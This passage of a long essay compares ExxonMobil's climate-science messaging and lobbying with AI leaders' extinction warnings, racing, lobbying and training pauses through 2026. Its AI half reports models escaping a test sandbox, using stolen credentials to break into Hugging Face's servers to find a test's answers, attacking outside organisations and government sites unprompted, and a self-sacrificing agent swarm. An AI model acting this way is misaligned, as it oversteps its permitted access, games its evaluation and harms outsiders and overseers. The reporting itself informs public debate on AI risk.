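ExxonMobil first objected that a few sentences in two of the advertorials undercut the whole analysis. Oreskes and Supran replied in *Yes, ExxonMobil misled the public* (2017) that they had included both advertorials in the study. The company then commissioned a review from Kimberly Neuendorf, a professor of communication at Cleveland State University, and filed it in a Texas court in March 2018 (Legal Newsline, *Exxon-funded analysis criticizes study that claimed company misled public about climate change*). Neuendorf argued that coders should not know a study's purpose, but these coders had designed the study. One of them had also publicly accused the company in 2015, before the study began. Neuendorf called the work "unreliable, invalid, biased, not generalizable, and not replicable", according to excerpts in Washington Free Beacon's *New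 Study Undermines Accusation ExxonMobil Tried to Mislead Public on Climate Change*.

Vijay Swarup, a vice president of ExxonMobil, argued the company's case in the journal that had published the original study (Swarup 2020, *Comment on ‘Assessing ExxonMobil’s climate change communications (1977–2014)’*). He complained that the researchers had looked at less than 3 percent of the company's advertorials and had blurred two separate companies, Exxon and Mobil. The second objection has some force, because Exxon wrote most of the early memos and Mobil bought the advertorials before the 1999 merger. A contradiction between the memos and those advertorials does not necessarily show that either company said one thing privately and another publicly.

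In *Reply to Comment on ‘Assessing ExxonMobil’s climate change communications (1977–2014)’*, Supran and Oreskes (2020) filled that gap with a Mobil status report from 1983. Mobil's staff wrote that carbon dioxide would probably double within the next century, that this could warm the planet by 1.7 to 3.3 °C, and that governments might respond by restricting fossil fuels. They also noted "considerable scientific uncertainty", which was fair in 1983. Together with Bernstein's primer, the report is good evidence that Mobil understood the mainstream science before it bought most of its advertorials on the subject.

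In response to criticism of their sample, Supran and Oreskes said that at most 4 percent of the advertorials took any position on warming, so the relevant set was bound to be small. In an addendum to the original paper, they widened the search to 1,448 advertisements and found 39 from 1989 to 2004 that took a position on the cause. Of these, 72 percent expressed doubt and 21 percent acknowledged human-caused warming, compared with 81 and 12 percent in the original paper. They say the addendum made them more confident, which is reasonable given the larger sample, though the contrast shrank a little.

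They also point out in their reply that ExxonMobil paid Neuendorf and that Swarup did not disclose the payment. That is a good reason to read the review carefully, but it doesn't answer the complaint about blind coding. Two people with the same theory can agree and both be biased. Independent coders who did not know where each passage came from would have been better. They might have classified some documents differently, but it is hard to see how they could have read Mobil's 1997 advertorials as endorsing the consensus.

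### Counting the costs but not the benefits

The other half of the message relied on economists. In *Weaponizing economics*, Franta (2021) traces a series of studies that the API commissioned from the consulting firm Charles River Associates. In the first, from 1991, the economist David Montgomery estimated that cutting US emissions by 20 percent would need a tax of $200 a ton and would lower national output by 1.7 percent by 2020. William O'Keefe, an API executive, cited the firm in a letter to the *New York Times* as "an economics research organization" and did not mention that the API had paid it.

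The 1997 study of the proposed Kyoto treaty shows how the method worked. Montgomery and two colleagues, Paul Bernstein and Thomas Rutherford, first projected that without any climate policy, emissions in rich countries would grow by about 60 percent by 2030. They then assumed that a treaty would hold emissions at 1990 levels from 2010 onwards, and took the difference between the two paths as the amount to cut. They modelled the world economy in terms of labour, capital and energy, with fixed numbers for how easily each could replace the others, and calculated how far energy prices would have to rise for people to reduce their use enough. The required increase was equivalent to a tax of $200 to $350 per ton in 2010, rising to between $430 and $580 in 2030. They converted this into lost output and jobs.

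The economists assumed that clean energy would always cost six times as much as fossil fuel, or four times in their optimistic case, so it hardly figured in the results. They also assumed that the economy was already running as well as it could, so any limit on emissions had to make people poorer. And they left out the damage that cutting emissions would prevent. Paul Bernstein (not the Mobil scientist who wrote the primer) told Franta that the API probably knew the models would show a cost, and now regrets that the reports could not give "the whole story".

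Bernstein thinks the models were suitable for comparing ways of reaching a target, but not for deciding whether to have one. The results were not unusual for the time. Wharton Econometric Forecasting Associates, another consulting firm that the industry hired, also predicted high costs, and a programme at MIT that took some oil money later did too. But the Clinton administration's estimates were lower. The 1997 study put the cost of a treaty at double the government's figure, and in 1998 Montgomery and Bernstein wrote another report for the API that put the cost of Kyoto at ten times the government's figure.

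The bigger problem was how politicians and companies used the numbers. Mobil quoted the 1997 study in an advertorial without mentioning that the API, which Mobil belonged to, had paid for it. Senator Chuck Hagel quoted the study in the Senate without mentioning the funding or the benefits it left out. In 2009 Representative Virginia Foxx was still calling the firm "independent".

### The API's definition of victory

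In April 1998, Joe Walker of the API sent a draft plan to a group that included people from Exxon, Chevron, the utility Southern Company and several conservative think tanks. Four months earlier, negotiators in Kyoto had agreed that rich countries should cut their emissions to about 5 percent below 1990 levels. Walker (1998) complained in *Global Climate Science Communications Action Plan* that industry had "ceded the science and fought on the economic issues". He and his colleagues thought that fighting on cost alone made the United States look selfish, and that American negotiators would be in a stronger moral position if industry could show that the science did not support the treaty.

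The group defined victory in advance as the point when ordinary people and the media recognised uncertainties in climate science, news coverage gave "balance" to those who challenged the science, and industry leaders understood the uncertainties well enough to argue the case. Supporters of Kyoto would by then seem "out of touch with reality". These conditions all concerned what people thought about the science, so they could be met whatever scientists went on to find.

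To do this, the planners proposed to recruit and train five scientists who were new to the debate. These scientists would brief science writers in the 20 largest media markets and write a steady stream of opinion columns. The media work would cost $600,000 plus advertising. A new Global Climate Science Data Center, with a budget of $5 million over at least two years, would serve as an alternative to the IPCC and give grants for "advocacy on climate science". Another $300,000 would pay for work with politicians and schools, because the planners expected that teaching children about the uncertainties would "begin to erect a barrier" against future treaties. The money might come from the API, its members and other trade associations, and would go through groups such as the Marshall Institute, the Competitive Enterprise Institute and Frontiers of Freedom. The planners would track progress by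 polling and by counting sceptical articles and talk-show appearances.

Someone leaked the draft that same month, and by April 27 it was under attack in the House of Representatives, according to the Congressional Record (1998). The draft is excellent evidence of what these people wanted, but it doesn't show that they did it. Walker was still looking for sponsors, and Brulle found no sign of a major publicity campaign by the coalition that year.

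### From doubt to "risk", 2000 to 2026

BP left the Global Climate Coalition in 1996, and most of the other big oil companies followed over the next few years. The coalition closed in early 2002, but ExxonMobil continued to cast doubt on climate science. *ExxonMobil Accurately Projected Rising Temperatures While Publicly Disparaging Climate Science* (Sadai, 2023) cites statements by ExxonMobil executives between 2000 and 2013 that questioned the science, even though the company's own forecasts were accurate. In 2007 ExxonMobil was still telling newspaper readers that climate science "remains extraordinarily complex".

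By then, though, ExxonMobil's usual public language had changed. From 2005 onwards, 15 of the advertorials in the addendum acknowledged human-caused warming, but 14 did so only by implication, mostly by discussing efficiency or new technology. Thirteen used the word "risk". Writing about "the risk of climate change" lets a company sound concerned without saying that warming is already happening or what causes it. *Rhetoric and frame analysis of ExxonMobil's climate change communications* (Supran and Oreskes, 2021) used software to compare word use across 180 documents and found that the company's public material also heavily emphasized consumer "demand" for energy. This implies that oil companies merely supply what people want, which is partly true but leaves out what they had done to influence what people wanted from energy policy. ExxonMobil also came to support a carbon tax.

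The argument about cost lasted longer. When President Trump announced in 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris climate agreement, he cited a study by Montgomery, Bernstein and others, who had moved to another consulting firm. The American Council for Capital Formation, a business group, had paid for the study.

ExxonMobil has also campaigned over its own history, telling members of the European Parliament and its social media audience that Neuendorf had refuted the 2017 study. The argument was still going on in September 2026, when the journalist Amy Westervelt published a book on corporate propaganda. In an interview, *Amy Westervelt on the Corporate Poisoning of the Information Aquifer* (Green, 2026), she complains that people now treat disinformation as a product of social media and forget the organised corporate effort behind much of it. One of her examples is the pipeline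 company Energy Transfer's publicity against the Standing Rock protests. She describes how corporate disinformation developed, but doesn't measure how common outright doubt about the science still is in oil companies' messages.

### Did it delay action?

Supran and Oreskes measured what a company published. The evidence that readers believed it, or that governments acted differently as a result, is much weaker.

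The people involved contradicted each other about media coverage. Harrison's firm boasted in its promotional material that the coalition had "successfully turned the tide on press coverage" of climate science. Yet after Kyoto, Tom Wathen of the National Environmental Trust wrote that most news stories now treated global warming as the view of the overwhelming number of mainstream scientists. Walker quoted Wathen in the API plan as proof that industry was losing. None of the three is a very reliable source, because Harrison wanted clients, Wathen wanted credit for his movement and Walker wanted money.

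The evidence that the industry changed public belief is also weak. O'Keefe, who also chaired the coalition, said its $13 million advertising campaign with other trade groups in late 1997 had been very successful in turning opinion against Kyoto. A few months later, Walker's group at the API, where O'Keefe had been an executive, wrote that there was little or no public resistance to the treaty. The group did have a poll of 1,100 "informed Americans", in which 58 percent became more likely to oppose Kyoto after hearing that some scientists doubted the human role. This suggests that doubt could sway people who heard it, but it doesn't show how many people heard it or whether the effect lasted. Supran and Oreskes also cite an experiment by Cooper and Nownes in which a real ExxonMobil advertorial changed how important readers thought an issue was, which is different from changing what they believed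 about the climate.

Kyoto is the usual example of the campaign's success. In July 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution from Robert Byrd and Hagel, which opposed any climate treaty that exempted developing countries or seriously harmed the US economy. The coalition had lobbied for it, with weekly meetings in Congress by O'Keefe's account, and Hagel used the API's cost figures to argue for it. The industry therefore helped make the case, but given the margin, the resolution would very probably have passed anyway. Neither of its conditions mentioned scientific uncertainty. The big advertising campaign didn't start until September, and the API plan came later still. When the coalition and its allies tried to raise money for another campaign in 1998, the members weren't interested because they thought the Senate had already settled the matter.

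There is better evidence that lobbying mattered in 2001, when President George W. Bush withdrew from the treaty. Talking points for a White House meeting with the coalition that June included the line that the president "rejected Kyoto, in part, based on input from you". Governments rarely say that lobbying influenced them. Still, the officials may have been flattering their guests, "in part" doesn't show how much the input mattered, and the Senate had no intention of ratifying the treaty when Bush took office.

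The evidence that the industry influenced policy is stronger for domestic legislation than for Kyoto. In 1993 President Clinton proposed the BTU tax, which would have taxed fuels by their energy content. The API and other industry groups used a new study by Montgomery that predicted the loss of nearly 400,000 jobs, and they spent millions of dollars threatening the re-election of Democratic senators in swing states. The tax failed in the Senate. Partisanship and foreign free-riding explain less here than elsewhere, because Clinton's party controlled both houses and a domestic tax did not depend on other countries' promises. In 2003 the Senate voted 55 to 43 against a limit on emissions with tradable permits, after a debate in which opponents quoted Charles River Associates. If seven senators had changed sides, the limit would have passed the Senate, though the House and President Bush would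 still have had to agree.

In these cases the industry's most effective argument was cost, and it may have worked because voters do dislike expensive energy. Senators from coal and oil states had their own reasons to vote no, regardless of the API. Academic economists had also urged delay well before the coalition existed. In a 1983 National Academy of Sciences report, Thomas Schelling of Harvard and William Nordhaus of Yale suggested that adapting to a warmer world might be cheaper than preventing it. Franta objects that they gave no detailed analysis to support this, but the idea was respectable and useful to politicians who did not want to act.

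Free-riding would also have made a treaty difficult. Each country pays for its own cuts while the whole world shares the benefit, so every government is tempted to let others go first. The coalition exploited this at Rio by demanding that developing countries cut emissions at the same time as rich ones, a demand it had good reason to think they would refuse.

Partisanship is harder to treat as a separate cause. Republican senators helped defeat climate bills in 2003, 2005 and 2008, even though Republicans such as John McCain and John Warner had co-written them. But several of the think tanks in the API plan existed to persuade conservatives. If they succeeded, the campaign caused some of what looks like partisanship, though no one can test how Republicans would have voted without those think tanks.

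In his paper, Brulle lists the coalition as one influence among many and notes that the government did not limit US carbon emissions while the coalition existed. He went further in Grist's *How the Global Climate Coalition derailed climate action*, crediting it with "enormous success". The documents show that the industry set out to delay climate policy, gave politicians misleading material to that end, and was usually on the winning side. It is reasonable to infer that the industry caused some delay, probably more through lobbying and cost estimates than through doubt about the science. How much warming resulted is far more speculative. Kyoto asked for small cuts, so American membership alone would have changed the temperature very little. The effect would have been large only if an early start had led to cheaper clean energy and tougher agreements later, which is plausible but can't be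 established from the industry's documents.

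## What have AI leaders said about extinction, and what have their companies done?

The founders of today's AI companies worried publicly about their product before they had one, in blog posts, interviews and speeches. Some gave the danger as a reason for starting a company. Exxon, by contrast, had been selling oil for about a century when its scientists warned managers about warming.

### Early warnings and the 2023 statement

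Shane Legg co-founded DeepMind, now part of Google, in 2010. The next year he told an interviewer from the forum LessWrong that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century". He put the chance that badly made AI would cause human extinction at somewhere between 5 and 50 percent, and added that nobody had a good estimate.

Amodei's concern has been on record since October 2013, when he was a biophysicist at Stanford and joined a long discussion of strategy with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute, a Berkeley nonprofit whose founder had argued for years that superhuman AI could wipe out humanity, published an edited transcript. Amodei says he began working in AI in 2014 and on its risks in 2016. That year he co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which dealt with accidents far smaller than extinction, such as a cleaning robot knocking over a vase.

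Elon Musk and Sam Altman used more dramatic language. In October 2014 Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX, told an audience at MIT that AI was probably humanity's biggest existential threat, and compared building it to "summoning the demon". In February 2015 Altman, who ran the startup investor Y Combinator, wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". A few months later he joked at a conference that AI would most likely end the world, but that there would be great companies in the meantime. In December 2015 the two men and several others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit laboratory. None of them had a chatbot to sell at the time, so these early remarks were probably not advertising for one.

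In 2023 the warnings became nearly an industry position. In March the Future of Life Institute published its letter asking for a six-month pause. Musk, who had registered a new AI company, xAI, in Nevada about two weeks earlier, signed it. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not. In May Altman told a Senate subcommittee that if the technology goes wrong, "it can go quite wrong", and proposed a federal agency to license the most powerful models.

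The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published its *Statement on AI Risk* two weeks later, on May 30. The 22-word statement begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". The organisers kept it short so that people who disagreed about the details could all sign, and more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers initially did. They included Altman, Amodei, Legg, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and Microsoft's chief technology officer Kevin Scott. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not sign. Because the short text did not specify how likely extinction was, someone who put the chance at 1 percent could sign as honestly as someone who put it at 50 percent. Signing also did not commit anyone to do anything differently at their own company.

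That July, OpenAI wrote that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could lead to "the disempowerment of humanity or even human extinction". It set up a new team to work out how to control such systems and promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then.

### A softer tone, 2024 to 2025

Altman then began to sound much less worried. In December 2024 he told a *New York Times* conference that artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people at most intellectual work, would arrive sooner than most people thought and "matter much less". When a senator asked him at a hearing in May 2025 about requiring companies to get government approval before releasing a model, he said this "would be disastrous", though he had suggested a licensing agency himself two years earlier. The two positions don't strictly contradict each other, because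 his earlier proposal covered only models above some threshold of capability. But OpenAI's models were much more capable by 2025, so by his earlier reasoning the case for licensing them should have been stronger.

The US government's attitude to AI safety had changed too. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety".

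The other leaders softened their warnings less. Musk said in March 2024 that he put the chance of AI ending humanity at about 10 or 20 percent. Amodei published a long essay about the benefits of AI that October, but in September 2025 he told an Axios event that there was a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly". He didn't say how much of that 25 percent was extinction.

### The warnings of 2026

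Amodei wrote at length about the dangers again in his January essay, and by July the companies were reporting incidents of their own. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes how two OpenAI models, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research system, broke out of a closed test environment. They used an unknown software flaw to reach the internet, then used stolen credentials to get into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. They were looking for the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing.

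Anthropic soon disclosed that three of its models had hacked into three other organisations during tests, and Meta reported a similar case in August, according to Veiga. People had switched off some of the safeguards in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases, and nobody was hurt. The incidents were still the first widely known examples of models from several companies attacking outsiders without being instructed to.

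On July 28, employees of the frontier AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories on its first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and more than 1,200 by the next. Amodei and several other founders of Anthropic signed, as did Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, and Anca Dragan, who heads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. The signatories were worried about companies using AI to automate AI development. They saw "a real risk" that capabilities would grow too fast for people to understand or control the resulting systems.

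This letter described how things might go wrong more specifically than the 2023 statement did. Its signatories also asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing, but they did not ask any company to slow down at that point. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told Nolan that many of the signatories he had spoken to did not want a pause, but wanted to be able to slow down later, with someone outside the companies checking that everyone did.

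Within six weeks, the leaders were talking about slowing AI development immediately. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, cites a Bloomberg report that Altman had talked to staff at a meeting about a voluntary pause alongside rival companies. That weekend, after Amodei's essay came out, Altman wrote that pacing did not mean stopping, but that development "should be slower than it otherwise could be".

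In the September essay, Amodei gives two reasons for changing his mind. The first is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because models were helping to build their successors. The second is the Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, and some agents sacrificed themselves for the group. This incident made him fear that a swarm could take over the internet.

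Amodei also explains why he did not support a pause in 2023, the year he signed the extinction statement. Models then were too weak to deceive anyone well or act coherently in the world, so he thought researchers could have learned little from studying them during a pause. He compares such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argues that models are now worth studying, and that a pause of even one or two years could greatly reduce the risk. This is a reasonable argument about when a pause would be most useful, though it also meant that Anthropic had no reason to slow down while it was catching up.

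By November he had added an outline for legislation, but he still called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable".

### The leaders who disagree

Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that AI companies use. In a September 2026 interview for CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"*, he called predictions that AI could destroy humanity within a few years irresponsible and unscientific. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI doomsday fears* (Revell, 2026) reports that he put the chance of AI ending the world by 2030 at zero and preferred existing laws to new AI regulation.

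Dina (2026) reports in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* that only weeks earlier Huang had said companies should pace themselves if they felt out of control. He may have meant that only careless companies needed to slow down. But nobody has the evidence to support a figure of exactly zero, and his answer covers only the next few years, so someone could accept it and still think AI was quite likely to kill everyone in the 2030s.

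Zuckerberg has long been sceptical. In 2017 he called people who talked up doomsday scenarios about AI "pretty irresponsible", which started a public quarrel with Musk. In 2026 he argued that market forces and competition would push companies to make their models safe (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*). *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (ABC News, 2026) reports that he thinks safety is up to each company. His own chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, had signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July.

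Huang and Zuckerberg sound more like the oil companies of the 1990s than Amodei does. But no leaked memo has shown that either man privately believes something else, so they may honestly disagree about the risk rather than be running a campaign to spread doubt.

### Racing

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within weeks Google's managers had declared a "code red" and were rushing to catch up. The next year Google merged its two main AI laboratories under Hassabis. OpenAI dissolved its team for controlling superintelligence in May 2024, less than a year after announcing it. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, resigned and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". *Fortune* reported that the team never received the computing power OpenAI had promised. In November 2025 Altman said the company had committed about $1.4 trillion to data centres over eight years.

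OpenAI has also moved quickly after its own warnings. On August 7, 2026, it announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in its next model, Astra, and would slow its development, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). By September 11, GPT-6 Astra was on the market. It was so popular, Siddiqui reports, that OpenAI had to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. Five weeks is very fast for a model in the company's highest risk category, though it may have been enough time to add good safeguards.

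Anthropic started out more reluctant to race. In a 2023 statement of its views on safety, it said it withheld some of its research to avoid speeding up progress in AI. That year, TechCrunch reported on an investor pitch in which Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 might be too far ahead for anyone to catch. By late 2026 Anthropic was one of those companies. The evaluation group METR, which Anthropic had invited to examine its internal data, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

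On November 19 Anthropic became the first major AI laboratory to list its shares. It sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising about $81 billion in the largest listing on record. By the end of the day the company was worth roughly $1.75 trillion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Amodei and his colleagues now have outside shareholders who will expect growth, but Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may legally weigh its mission against profit.

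Musk's SpaceX, which had bought xAI in February, set the previous record in June by raising about $75 billion. xAI released its first chatbot, Grok, in November 2023, less than eight months after Musk signed the letter calling for a pause. In 2024 xAI built one of the world's largest AI computing centres, in Memphis, in about four months.

In early 2026 Alphabet, Google's parent company, planned to spend $175 billion to $185 billion that year on data centres and other equipment, and Meta planned to spend $115 billion to $135 billion. The head of Google's AI laboratory had signed the extinction statement, unlike the head of Meta, but that difference was not evident from the companies' spending plans.

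### Lobbying

In May 2023 Altman toured the world's capitals and called for international rules on AI. On May 24, six days before the extinction statement, he told reporters in London that OpenAI might leave the European Union if it could not comply with the draft AI Act. He took this back two days later. *Time* magazine then obtained documents showing that OpenAI had lobbied EU officials in 2022 not to treat general-purpose models such as GPT-3 as inherently "high-risk", a label that brings strict duties. Google and Microsoft had made similar requests.

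Those duties were written mainly for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, so this was less hypocritical than it sounds. The EU later published a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, with a safety and security chapter that covers severe risks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, xAI signed only that chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, is a better test because it dealt directly with catastrophes. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan and be able to shut the models down. The state could have sued them if a model caused mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage.

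OpenAI opposed the bill, arguing that it would drive away talent and that regulation should be federal. Google and Meta also opposed it. Anthropic first asked for changes, including removing the state's power to sue before any harm occurred. After the legislature made many of those changes, Anthropic told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Musk supported the bill, even though it would have applied to xAI, and more than 100 current and former employees of the leading companies asked Newsom to sign it. Newsom vetoed it that September.

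The following year California passed SB 53, a milder law. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but it does not create new liability for disasters. Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed. OpenAI asked Newsom to let companies comply by following federal or European rules instead.

Companies have fought hardest over federal pre-emption, in which Congress stops the states from making their own AI laws. In March 2025 OpenAI and Google asked the White House to support it. House Republicans then passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation in a budget bill, with no federal safety rules to replace the state ones. The *Financial Times* reported that lobbyists for Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon were pressing the Senate to agree. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, attacked the ban in the *New York Times*, and the Senate removed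 it by 99 votes to 1. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he still thinks states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas. He also opposes any weakening of companies' liability for harm.

The same split appeared in campaign money. A political group called Leading the Future started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Brockman gave his own money, and OpenAI gave none. The group favours light federal rules that override state laws, and its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a bill like SB 53. Meta set up its own groups to support friendly candidates in state elections and gave them tens of millions of dollars. Anthropic, by contrast, gave $20 million in February 2026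 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger AI safety laws.

Nvidia has focused on other issues. SiliconANGLE reports that days before the employees' letter, the company joined other large technology firms in urging policymakers not to ban open-source models, which anyone can download and modify.

OpenAI's lobbying has not matched its leaders' warnings well. It has usually asked for a lighter law, or a federal law that did not yet exist, while its chief executive described the risk as global and enormous. Meta has also mostly lobbied against regulation, but this matches what Zuckerberg says. Anthropic's lobbying has been the closest to its warnings, although it helped to weaken SB 1047 before speaking in favour of the bill. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the industry closely and often criticises it, judges Anthropic's wider record similarly. In *On Dario's Second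 Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he writes that the company sometimes does the right thing against its own interests and sometimes doesn't.

### Restraint

AI companies were holding models back well before 2026. OpenAI delayed the full version of GPT-2 for nine months in 2019 because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce false or abusive text. Anthropic had a working version of Claude in the summer of 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT, but did not release it until the following March. Anthropic says it waited partly to avoid setting off a race, which OpenAI started with ChatGPT.

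The delays of 2026 were different because some of them interrupted training as well as release.

| Announced in 2026 | Company | What it held back | For how long | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 7 | OpenAI | Internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules | Until the work met them | It could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities |
| August 18 | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | The Hugging Face incident and the findings about Astra |
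| Late September | OpenAI | Training of its latest models | Until October 1 | It needed additional safeguards |
| September 28 | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No date given | The model "didn't quite meet the bar" |
| November 30 | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, until January | A higher standard of security and alignment |

Reinforcement learning, the stage OpenAI paused in August, trains a model by trial and error against a score. OpenAI also put its largest planned run of this kind on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The slowdown followed OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in 2023, in which the company promised to hold back a model with critical abilities until it had adequate safeguards. OpenAI slowed down when it thought it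 might have such a model.

The September pause came after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved in unexpected ways on federal government websites over the summer. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reported that the company expected to have to "hit pause" again. OpenAI later wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* that the pause had ended on October 1. It also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent at finishing tasks but was not safe enough against unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI had a real problem to fix, but the timing of the announcement was also convenient for the company. It came a day before AI executives met President Trump, as Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*.

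Anthropic's delay was the only one in the table that followed neither an incident nor an alarming test result. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage of Amodei's essay in which he says the company had decided that the next generation of models needed better alignment and security than were in place at the time. Pretraining is the first stage of making a model, in which it learns to predict text. Amodei argued that six weeks was a lot to give up when the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The company's shares rose 15.9 percent that day, which suggests that investors didn't mind, though share prices move for many reasons.

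Anthropic's six-week postponement of one training run delays dangerous AI capabilities by much less than six weeks. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, estimated the delay using the group's model of how AI speeds up its own development (Lifland, 2026). The median estimate is only two to three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. The postponement could be expensive for Anthropic and still do very little for anyone else, because Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods in the meantime.

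Lifland was more impressed by a less noticed promise. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. If Anthropic kept this up throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, Lifland expects it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four. These figures are medians of very uncertain forecasts. The wait is shorter than the training delay, but it applies to every new frontier model and directly slows the use of each model to build the next. Lifland wants a much longer slowdown than Amodei does, but he praised the waiting period and gave the training delay some credit, so he doesn't seem to have been looking for reasons to dismiss them.

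Some of the year's delays were involuntary, so they aren't evidence of the companies' caution. Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls. Nolan reports that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials decided it had similar capabilities.

Zuckerberg, who rejects an industry-wide slowdown, said that Meta had delayed its Muse model for months, according to Business Times' *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse for Months* (2026). That is longer than any delay in the table whose length is known. Hassabis proposed a standards body in July to test new models before their general release, but this proposal is not itself an act of restraint, and Google DeepMind has less of a record of pausing than OpenAI or Anthropic.

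### Why build it, then?

Nearly every founder has justified building AI by saying, in some form, that somebody else would build it less carefully. In a May 2015 email made public in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman told Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good if "someone other than Google" did it first. In 2018 OpenAI promised in its charter to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to building general AI before it did. OpenAI has never publicly done so. Amodei and other OpenAI employees left and founded Anthropic in 2021, partly because they disagreed with OpenAI about safety. Musk founded xAI after falling out with OpenAI, and said in 2025 that since AI was coming anyway, he would rather be a participant than a spectator.

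Amodei makes the most developed case. He argues that many organisations can build powerful AI, so it would arrive even if one careful company stayed out, perhaps in the hands of an authoritarian state. But he thinks the danger depends on how developers behave, so he expects a careful company to reduce it by making its own models safer and by changing how its rivals behave. He calls this effect on rivals a "Race to the Top". Other companies can copy the careful company's published safety techniques, and they have to match its good practices if they want to hire the same people. When a practice leads recruits to choose Anthropic, Amodei tells them to mention it to the companies they turned down. He says that after a few such messages, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

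Some evidence suggests that this works. Anthropic published a policy in September 2023 that tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. OpenAI published a framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Governments and outside researchers were also asking for such policies, so Anthropic can't take all the credit.

But companies can also copy each other in weakening their safety commitments. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework so that it could relax some safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without them. In February 2026 *Time* reported that Anthropic had dropped its central pledge not to train a model unless it could guarantee beforehand that its safety measures were adequate. Its executives argued that stopping while others went ahead would help nobody. That may be true, but it means that Anthropic's caution depended on its competitors'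 caution, although the Race to the Top was supposed to lead competitors to follow Anthropic's example.

Amodei says the strategy works best for the company in the lead, even though leading speeds up AI development. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic therefore pushes others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices. This is a bad tradeoff if even the best practices are far from good enough, as Mowshowitz thinks they are. He also points out, and Amodei concedes in a footnote, that a company can encourage better practices without being in the lead. If so, there is a much stronger case for having a careful company than for that company being first.

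The premise that others would build it anyway was also more convincing when Anthropic was small. In 2021 OpenAI and Google were already building large models, and they would very probably have continued without Anthropic. Now Anthropic is one of the companies that others feel they have to keep up with. Each founder who accepted the argument added a competitor, which makes the argument more plausible to the next founder.

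The case for having a careful company in the lead also depends on whether careful people can make these systems safe in the time available. Amodei believes they can, and writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise, but he does not say what evidence would change his mind. Lifland thinks that making the risk very low would take a slowdown of many years, far longer than the US lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. He would resume only if that failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing the race. He therefore sees a careful company in the lead as a fallback if diplomacy fails, and the United States has not yet tried the diplomacy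 he proposes.

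## What do AI companies still keep private?

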